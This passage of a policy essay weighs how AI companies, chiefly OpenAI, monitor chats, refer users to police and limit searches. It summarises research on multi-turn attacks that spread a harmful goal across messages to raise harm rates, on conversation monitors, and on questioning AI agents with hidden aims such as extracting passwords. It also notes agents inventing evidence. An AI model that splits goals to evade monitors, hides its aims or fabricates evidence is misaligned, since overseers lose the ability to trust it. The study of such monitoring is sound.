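OpenAI made an exception for minors soon after announcing its position on self-harm. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, the company said it would try to contact the parents of a minor who showed signs of distress and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. OpenAI thereby announced that it was expanding its safety searches to a new purpose. The expansion is easier to justify for a child than for an adult, although a police visit can still make a mental health crisis worse.

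The same policy relied on software that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the software partly to keep ChatGPT from having flirtatious conversations with teenagers or discussing suicide with them. In October 2026 the company announced another use. Bot Mutiny reports that users who seem to be under 18 will get stricter limits on information that could help with violence, even if their chats show no violent intent. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager might get a less useful answer, which is a fairly small harm. The harm would be much greater if OpenAI later used the age estimate to help decide whom to report.

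OpenAI uses safety summaries, temporary notes that carry warning signs between conversations, for self-harm and violence. It has said that it may explore "similar methods" for biology and cyber safety, with careful safeguards. The company announced this idea before acting on it and may never go ahead, so it isn't function creep.

Extending the software from violence to cybersecurity and biology would be a large change. Few people write about hurting a former partner, but a security engineer may ask about software vulnerabilities every day, and a virology student may spend months asking about dangerous viruses. The software could end up keeping notes on many people because of their jobs. OpenAI would need to test the software's false positive rate on these people, since the rate for conversations about violence would be a poor guide.

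#### New users of the data

Governments are also asking OpenAI for more information. Requests for the content of users' data rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to nearly twice that in the first half of 2026. Requests for other account information rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only 1 of the 10 emergency requests.

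This growth doesn't necessarily mean that safety searches have spread beyond their first purpose, since the police could already ask for chats and some of the increase may come from ChatGPT having more users. It still affects what a moderator should write down. If a reviewer notes that a man "may be planning an assault" and then clears him, investigators in an unrelated case might later obtain the note without the explanation of why he was cleared.

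OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which could make it easier to detect whether the company has lowered its threshold for referrals. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not promised to include the number of referrals in each country. Even an overall total for each period would let outsiders see a sudden rise and ask whether users had become more dangerous or OpenAI had changed its threshold.

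### When does one step lead to the next?

When OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025, some people immediately predicted that the monitoring would expand. Al-Sibai collected their reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The monitoring did expand, but that doesn't show that the first step caused the expansion. OpenAI might have loosened its criteria after Tumbler Ridge regardless of what it had announced in August.

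The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that a first step can make a later one more likely even if the two are logically distinct. On his account, anyone who predicts that safety searches will spread beyond their first purpose should be able to explain how the first use would make later ones more likely.

One of his mechanisms is lower cost. Suppose a city installs street cameras to deter muggers. Some residents oppose face recognition only because the whole system would be too expensive. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition is cheap, and those residents may support it.

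Safety searches by AI moderators can easily spread beyond their first purpose. Most of the expense of searching old chats comes from storing them, building the software and hiring reviewers. Once a company has done this to prevent murders, it can search for insults to a politician by changing the software's instructions. A tool that recognizes only known files is less of a risk, because someone would have to build a different tool to search for anything else.

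A first step can also change people's attitudes. Volokh argues that people often take an existing law as evidence that its underlying principle is right. If users get used to a company reading old chats after a threat, its staff may find it natural to read them after an ambiguous question. The Tyee (2026) similarly warns that if the Canadian government accepts OpenAI's promises as sufficient, other companies will cite the arrangement as precedent.

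People may also not resist small changes. Few users would protest if a company extended its searches from one month of chats to six weeks, but users might object to a jump straight to a year. The company could reach a year through several extensions that each seemed too small to protest.

However, people can make a slippery-slope argument against almost any safety measure, and refusing the first step also carries risks. If a company is so worried about searches spreading that it won't read a man's recent messages after he has threatened his ex-girlfriend, she may die, even though the later searches it feared might never have happened. The argument is much stronger against a general power to search everyone's history than against a narrow search with a clear trigger.

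Refusing a narrow step could make a broad one more likely. After a massacre, ministers and lawyers press a company to do more, and few people care about the difference between searching a month of chats and searching a year. If OpenAI had reported the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, it might have faced less pressure to lower its threshold for reporting other users.

### Do people hold back?

A search power can affect people before anyone uses it against them. Kornweitz writes that Red Crescent workers in Syria had been helping to enter aid recipients' biometric data in a UN database when the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data company that works with intelligence agencies. The workers feared that the Syrian government would think they were supplying information to the Americans and would punish them. Palantir had no access to the personal data, but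 the possibility of access was enough to put the workers in danger.

Researchers worry about a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful reading or speech because someone may be watching. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's revelations in June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell suddenly, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and the earlier upward trend turned into a decline. Other sets of articles didn't show the same pattern.

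The comparison makes a general fall in Wikipedia's popularity an unlikely explanation. But page views can't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the revelations, so fading interest in the attack may explain some of the fall. Penney's result is good evidence that something changed in June 2013, but weaker evidence of how many people were afraid.

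An experiment can isolate the effect of surveillance better. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity. All 255 then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on the Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it, share it or like it.

The reminder made participants who thought government surveillance was justified less willing to speak if they believed others disagreed with them. Those who thought it was unjustified didn't adjust in the same way. The study measured what people said they would do about one post. With only 255 participants, an effect confined to particular subgroups is also less certain than a simple difference between two groups. The study therefore can't support a general estimate of how much surveillance suppresses speech.

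Neither study covers chatbots, where people write privately and often want help, and the evidence on chatbots is thinner. In 2025 Jabari Kwesi and colleagues published interviews with 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects those with a therapist. The interviews suggest that some users speak freely because they misunderstand the risk, though the study didn't measure whether monitoring makes people hold back. These users may become more guarded as police referrals get more publicity.

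Some people have stronger reasons to hold back than others. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and must keep their clients' information confidential. A person who wants help not to act on violent thoughts also has reason to hold back, because an honest description of the thoughts could look like a threat.

OpenAI could measure the effect with a version of Penney's method. Without having staff read any chats, it could count how often people discussed suicide, violent feelings and unrelated subjects in the weeks before and after its October announcement about referrals. If only the sensitive conversations became less common, some people were probably holding back. The count couldn't show whether those people were planning violence or looking for help, so OpenAI would need to ask users directly.

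## What can be tried before a search, and what checks should govern one?

A company can often deal with a worrying request without investigating anyone. The moderator can hold back part of the answer, ask why the user wants it, or ask for proof of who the user is. These steps usually expose less about the user than a search of the account history, but each fails some people. If the company does search, a few rules can prevent many of the worst mistakes, although some of those rules cause delays or let a dangerous person go undetected.

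### Gentler steps

| Step | What the moderator learns | What the user exposes | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a limited answer | Little, except how the user reacts | Nothing new | Harmless users who need the details, and victims of people who don't |
| Asking the purpose | The user's explanation, which may be false | Whatever the user chooses to say | People who explain themselves badly or have a private reason |
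| Verifying identity | Who the user is | A legal name, and often a document and a photograph | People without documents or with a good reason to stay anonymous |
| Verifying a profession | Whether the user's work could explain the request | An employer or licence, and usually a name | Students, amateurs and people with an ordinary personal reason |

Starting with a limited answer usually makes sense because it requires no judgment about the user. If the man who wants an address says he has to serve court papers, the moderator can tell him how to have a professional process server deliver them. In US federal courts, a party to a case can't deliver the summons himself anyway. This answer gives an honest litigant most of what he needs while offering almost no help to a stalker.

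OpenAI's planned limits on weapons information would apply to all teenagers, so nobody would have to decide which ones are dangerous. But a 17-year-old who hunts with her father would get a worse answer.

A limited response can include an offer of help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to support. Such messages could reach someone who is frightened by his own thoughts but would never call a helpline unprompted.

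Limiting the answer doesn't prevent harm by people who don't need one. The Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office wasn't asking for instructions, so refusing to give any would not have protected the deputies.

Asking users why they want something can help when the right response depends on their purpose. But the people with the best reasons may be the least willing to give them. A woman applying for a restraining order may need her abuser's address so that the court can notify him, but not want to explain this to a chatbot on a shared computer.

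### A monitor that can ask questions

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built a monitor called TrajSafe that can take several steps gentler than a search during a conversation. It reads the conversation through the user's latest message, then either lets the assistant answer as usual or instructs it to add a mild safety warning, ask about the user's intent, leave something out, steer towards a harmless related goal, or refuse. TrajSafe uses only the current conversation, so it exposes nothing from the user's account history.

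The researchers first showed why a monitor should follow the whole conversation. They gave three models harmful goals, either in a single message or spread over several. Spreading the goal out raised the harm score from 9.9% to 86.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.8% to 42.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, and from 0% to 14.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In about 23% of their malicious scenarios, the user supplied information about a target and had the model turn it into something the user could act on, much as a stalker might.

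They then trained TrajSafe by rewarding it for preventing harm without interfering too much. The reward is

R = ½ × (1 − h) + ½ × s,

where h is how harmful the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and s measures whether TrajSafe intervened the right amount. If the user's goal is harmless, s is 1 when TrajSafe never intervenes and less than 0.3 when it intervenes even once. If the goal is malicious, s is 0 with no intervention and 1 with one or two. It then falls by 0.3 for each further intervention, until it reaches zero.

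In a harmless conversation of five turns, asking one question lowers the reward from 1 to 0.62. If the user is malicious, a question that prevents all the harm earns 1, while doing nothing and allowing the full harm earns 0. Under the earlier rule for when to act on a flag, TrajSafe should therefore ask a question only if there is at least a 28% chance that the user is malicious.

That is a very high bar for asking a polite question. In the invented service with 100 million users, a flagged user has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so a monitor that applied this bar to real users would almost never ask. A company could reasonably penalize asking less than refusing, but it shouldn't set the penalty at zero, because people would get tired of justifying ordinary questions.

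Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios. It reduced harm more than the existing external safeguards they tested, and rarely caused the assistant to refuse legitimate requests. The test supports using a monitor to steer a conversation away from harm, but it can't show how well questions reveal a real person's intent, because another language model played every user and followed a written plan. Real users might take offence, invent a better story or go to another chatbot. Almost half the test scenarios were malicious, so a company would also need to measure how often the monitor questions harmless people when nearly everyone is harmless.

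### Questioning AI agents

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether questioning can uncover a hidden aim. Its system, Bot-Mod, moderates social networks where AI agents post to each other, such as Moltbook. A person gives each agent its instructions, but the network has access only to the agent's posts.

Bot-Mod chooses between five explanations for an agent's post: the agent is taking part honestly, secretly promoting a product, pushing a political agenda, trying to extract information such as passwords, or posting spam. It estimates the probability of each from the post alone, then asks the agent up to three fixed questions.

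For each of the five aims, a language model calculates how likely an agent with that aim would be to give a particular answer. Bot-Mod then corrects for answers that are common whatever the agent's aim, and updates the probability of each aim. It doesn't try to judge whether the answer sounds honest.

For example, suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being a secret promoter and a 70% chance of being honest (the numbers are invented). If a promoter is three times as likely as an honest agent to give the first answer it gave, the chance that it is a promoter rises to 56%. A second answer that is equally strong evidence raises it to 79%. Bot-Mod stops early if the probabilities have settled.

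On posts based on Moltbook, Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on a combined version of F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, and 0.684 on cases that differed from its training data. Those scores were 22% and 14% better than the best alternative. Bot-Mod also beat systems in which a language model read the agent's answers and judged whether they were suspicious. This suggests that comparing explanations works better than judging whether an agent sounds truthful, but scores of around 0.7 still mean many mistakes.

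These results don't carry over directly to people. Bot-Mod's calculations rely on one language model predicting what another would write, and a frightened or angry person may write very differently. Researchers can also check the result against an agent's instructions, which state its aim, but a person may not have decided what to do. People can refuse to answer, even innocent people who find the question insulting. A dishonest person could have another chatbot write the answers.

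Al-Lawati and colleagues also treat each answer as independent evidence once the aim is fixed. This may be reasonable for an agent, but a person who has prepared one false story can use it to answer three questions. Counting those answers as independent would make the moderator far too confident.

The method's basic idea is still useful. If the moderator asks the man why he wants his ex-girlfriend's address, he will probably say "to serve court papers" whether or not this is true, so his answer is weak evidence. The moderator would learn more by asking whether he would let a process server deliver them, because someone who only wants the papers delivered has reason to agree, while someone who wants to confront her has reason to object. Even then, an honest man might object because he can't afford the fee.

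### Checking who is asking

For some requests, who is asking matters more than the reason they give. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A security tester and a criminal could ask it for the same thing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity to get more help with defensive work.

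This is a good use of an identity check because professionals can complete it before they need a sensitive answer, and everyone else can still use the ordinary service. Asking the man for his passport in the middle of a conversation about a custody case would be harder to justify.

An identity check also reveals little about intent. Liam Youens gave Docusearch his real name, address and telephone number when he ordered information about Amy Boyer, so even a perfect check would have let him through. A check can still discourage people who fear getting caught and make it harder for banned users to return.

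A person's profession is somewhat better evidence because it can explain the request, but it doesn't prevent abuse either. In 2016 an Associated Press investigation found that US police officers, who had passed every professional check, had used confidential databases to look up former partners and others.

Identity checks can also expose harmless people. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained the government ID photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside supplier. Many of them had sent in the photographs to appeal decisions about their age. A company can reduce this risk by having an outside service confirm only that someone is a licensed professional, without passing on the document.

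### Private Safety Processing, step by step

Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for businesses with zero data retention contracts, is a search that tries to expose as little as possible. OpenAI began introducing it in phases on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective, a consultancy, summarizes OpenAI's guide for customers, which adds important details to the August preview. The system works like this when the customer keeps the content:

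1. The customer sets up its own storage with Amazon or Microsoft.
2. OpenAI's software checks each exchange. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them in the customer's storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer also controls an encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.
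4. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard.
5. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, send OpenAI the relevant content.

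Under the sampling rule, the stored records can include exchanges that nobody found suspicious. OpenAI may need these to check what its classifiers miss, but customers who take "zero retention" to mean that no record exists will be surprised.

In its documentation for developers, which also refers to a technical white paper, OpenAI describes three arrangements for customers with special privacy terms:

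| Arrangement | Where the content is | When OpenAI staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | If the law requires it or the customer shares it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | When reviewing flagged content |

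The exception for possible child sexual abuse images applies to all three. OpenAI can also move a customer to Safety Retention for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. So its promise that staff won't read the content is conditional, though it at least tells the customer when the conditions change.

#### Does it matter that no employee reads the text?

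Whether staff or only software reads a chat matters a great deal to someone who has written about an illness or an affair, because a staff member, unlike a program, might gossip, recognize a neighbour's name or remember an embarrassing detail. If most of the people the software flags are flagged wrongly, keeping their chats from staff prevents most of the exposure.

But the software is still searching. It can combine questions someone asked on different days, infer something about that person, and cause the customer to lose its service. People who change what they write to avoid a flag may feel much the same whether a person or a program is reading.

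Automated reading can also make a mistake harder to correct. An OpenAI reviewer who sees only "violence, high severity" can't tell that the supposed threat comes from a novel. A wrongly accused customer who appeals may have to give OpenAI the text, losing some of the privacy the system was supposed to protect.

The person who wrote the message may have no part in this process. Suppose a counselling company builds an app on OpenAI's model, and the software raises an alert about one of the company's clients. OpenAI's appeal route is for the company. A manager at the counselling company might read the client's chats to answer the alert, even if no OpenAI employee does. The client may never learn that either company examined the chats.

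In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly says that the system moves the burden of keeping and examining evidence to customers instead of removing it. He thinks the design is feasible but will be difficult to verify.

OpenAI is working on part of that problem. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the company began a pilot in which its models process encrypted data inside isolated hardware. Customers can get independent evidence that the hardware is secure, a process called attestation. This could eventually let them confirm what happens to their data without taking OpenAI's word for it. Attestation wouldn't show that an alert was correct, since a program can run as promised and still mistake a novelist for a stalker. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the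 engineer who leads OpenAI's work on these systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

Private Safety Processing also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out. It wouldn't have protected the people in the known cases. Extending it to consumer plans would help with bans and more cautious answers, but not much with referrals. The police can't protect anyone if they are given only a category and a severity, so somebody would have to read the threat before calling them.

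### Checks on a search that goes ahead

| Check | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trigger | A reviewer searches on a hunch and finds a reason afterwards | Writing it down takes time in an emergency |
| Limited scope and time | One suspicion exposes years of someone's life | The search may miss evidence outside the limits |
| Duty to look for innocent explanations | The reviewer notices only what fits the suspicion | Staff read more, and may believe a planted excuse |
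| Human review | A software mistake leads directly to a ban or an arrest | A stranger reads private messages, and the decision takes longer |
| Notice | The user never learns of the search and can't correct it | It may warn someone dangerous |
| Disclosure of evidence | The user has to guess what the accusation is based on | It may teach evasion or expose someone who made a report |
| Appeal to a different reviewer | The company repeats its own mistake | Some dangerous users will talk their way back in |
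| Deletion | An old, mistaken suspicion affects a later case | The company may destroy evidence it later needs |
| Outside audit | Nobody discovers how often the company is wrong | Auditors may have to read private messages |

Recording what triggered a search and limiting its scope work best together. Before searching, the reviewer should write down the grounds for the search and which passages might confirm the suspicion or rule it out. The Google staff who looked through a father's family photographs might have stopped sooner if they had first had to explain why those pictures mattered.

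A human reviewer who sees a high risk score first may see danger in everything that follows. It would be better for the reviewer to read the messages and form a judgment before seeing the score. The reviewer should also open every passage the software cites, since AI agents sometimes invent evidence when they explain a decision.

#### Who controls the evidence?

*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between two kinds of court system to study how people report harassment on Discord. In an inquisitorial system, such as Germany's or France's, the judge actively helps gather evidence. In an adversarial system, such as Britain's or America's, the two sides gather and present the evidence, and the judge is more neutral. Earlier research suggests that people often find adversarial systems fairer, while inquisitorial systems aim more strongly to find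 the truth.

A study based on interviews with five Discord moderators and seven users found that reporting there was mostly inquisitorial, meaning that moderators decided what to collect and whom to ask. Users who reported abuse in private messages had to choose between handing over more of the conversation and having their report fail for lack of proof. Giving users more control over evidence could make the process fairer and protect their privacy. But a dishonest user could leave out messages that made them look bad, or fake a screenshot by copying someone else's name and picture. Courts can punish people who do this, but a ban is a weaker penalty because the user can often open another account.

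Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and in most Discord reports one user accuses another. An AI company has even more control than a Discord moderator because its own software flags the user, its staff collect the evidence and decide the case, and other staff usually hear the appeal.

A company could borrow some adversarial practices from trials without holding a trial for every flag. While the user can't yet know about the case, a second reviewer could argue his side, which is a practical way to enforce the duty to look for innocent explanations. Once it's safe to tell the user, he could point to other passages in his history that explain the suspicious ones. The company already has the originals, so forged screenshots are much less of a problem than on Discord, but it would still have to check whether he had left out anything important.

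Victims could have more control too. For example, a victim could submit a copy of the abusive material so that the company can search the suspect's account for matching text. Wang and colleagues also note that users who report abuse often don't learn what evidence moderators considered. Telling a victim which material matched, and whether the company had acted, would be better than the promise of action that OpenAI made in the stalking case.

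When a company sends the police evidence against a user, it should also send any evidence that helps him. That means sending the chatbot's replies too, which the Brazilian farmer's lawyer said were missing from his client's case.

#### Emergencies and warnings

Paperwork should not delay a search when someone is in immediate danger, such as when a man is driving to his ex-girlfriend's house with a gun. In certain emergencies, US wiretap law lets investigators start listening without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. An AI company could similarly let one reviewer open recent messages and call the police immediately, then require a written justification and a second review the next day.

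The exception needs a narrow definition, or every case will be treated as an emergency. It should require signs that someone may be hurt before an ordinary review could finish. Anthropic took about four days to report a user who had named its chief executive as a target. A company that believes a threat is urgent shouldn't follow the slow procedure and then cite that urgency to excuse the search.

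Notice is harder, because telling a man that staff are reading his threats could make him delete messages, switch to another chatbot or attack sooner. He might also blame his ex-girlfriend for reporting him, even if software had flagged his own words. Wiretap law again offers a compromise. It generally requires notice to the person named in the order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but a judge can postpone it. A company could delay notice while it has a specific reason to fear harm, but someone other than the original reviewer should have to renew the delay, or it will probably become permanent.

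The company can make the same compromise with evidence by showing the user the messages that led to a ban, but not the score or exact rule that flagged them. He can then explain what he wrote, and keeping the rule secret makes evasion harder. The company should also hide anything that would identify a person who reported him.

#### Deleting files and letting outsiders in

Deleting messages protects a harmless user from an old suspicion, but it can also prevent a company from correcting a failure to refer a dangerous one. If OpenAI had deleted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages after 30 days, for example, it could not have rechecked them under its looser referral criteria. A fair rule might be to delete the copied messages soon after a reviewer clears someone, but keep messages that led to a ban for violence longer, with restricted access. For cleared users, the company could still keep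 a short record of what triggered the search, its scope and its result, without the user's words or name.

Auditors could use those records to sample cases and check whether the search stayed within its limits. They would also need to read some of the original messages before the company deleted them, because a record can be filled out properly even when the judgment behind it was bad. OpenAI plans to publish community safety reports, the first of which Rijo says is due in early 2027. These can't replace audits, because a total number of referrals doesn't show whether any particular referral made sense.

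OpenAI has started giving outsiders more access for a different purpose. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced in November 2026 that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for resolving disputes. An audit of user investigations could use similar arrangements to keep private chats on the premises. It would need people who understand violence, privacy and criminal procedure, and they should be free to publish an embarrassing error rate.

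### One borderline request

A man whose ex-girlfriend has blocked his number asks how to find her new address. He says he has court papers for her. The moderator recommends a process server and doesn't help him find the address. This gives him a way to serve the papers without the moderator learning anything else about him.

He replies that he has no time for that. The moderator asks whether anything prevents someone else from delivering them, and he says he would rather do it himself. This is slightly worrying, but many people going through a custody dispute are impatient and short of money. Checking his identity wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show what he plans to do. If the conversation ended here, the company should keep withholding the address and not look into his history.

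Then he writes, "She'll be sorry when I turn up on Friday." Software flags the message, and a reviewer reads the conversation. He may be threatening to attack her on Friday, or he may mean that he will turn up at a custody hearing and win. The message is a specific reason to look further, but it doesn't justify reading everything he has ever written.

The reviewer records the message and limits the search to passages from the past 60 days about the ex-girlfriend, Friday or weapons. She sets a midnight deadline, which would leave the police all of Thursday to act. The software returns seven passages. Five are about a custody hearing on Friday morning, and in another he asks what to wear to it. In the seventh, from three weeks ago, he asks for the closing time of the shop where his ex-girlfriend works.

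A second reviewer has to argue the man's side. The reviewer opens the messages around the seventh passage and finds that the couple hand over their son outside the shop after her shift, which explains the question. The reviewers decide not to call the police, and the moderator still withholds the address. If the messages had instead described the man waiting outside the shop without her knowledge, the reviewers would have had a possible threat, a date and evidence that he was following her. They should then have called the police that night.

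The second account, which asked how to follow a car without being noticed, is so far linked to the first only by a shared internet address, which could belong to a block of flats. Before closing the case, the company can have software compare the accounts' devices and payment cards without opening any more chats. If they match, the case looks much worse, and the reviewers have good grounds to open the question about the car. If they don't match, the account stays closed, and the reviewers may have cleared a man who is planning to follow her, because he used a different phone and didn't pay. This is a serious drawback of limiting the search, and a company that adopts the limit has to accept that it will sometimes happen.

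Suppose the accounts don't match. The following week, after the hearing, the company tells the man that software flagged one of his messages and that two employees read passages from his history. It adds that nobody reported him, so he has no reason to blame his ex-girlfriend. He can see the passages and object to how the reviewers interpreted them. The company deletes its copies after 30 days unless he objects or an auditor has selected the case. The auditor could check whether the second reviewer opened the messages about the shop or only guessed that there was an innocent explanation.
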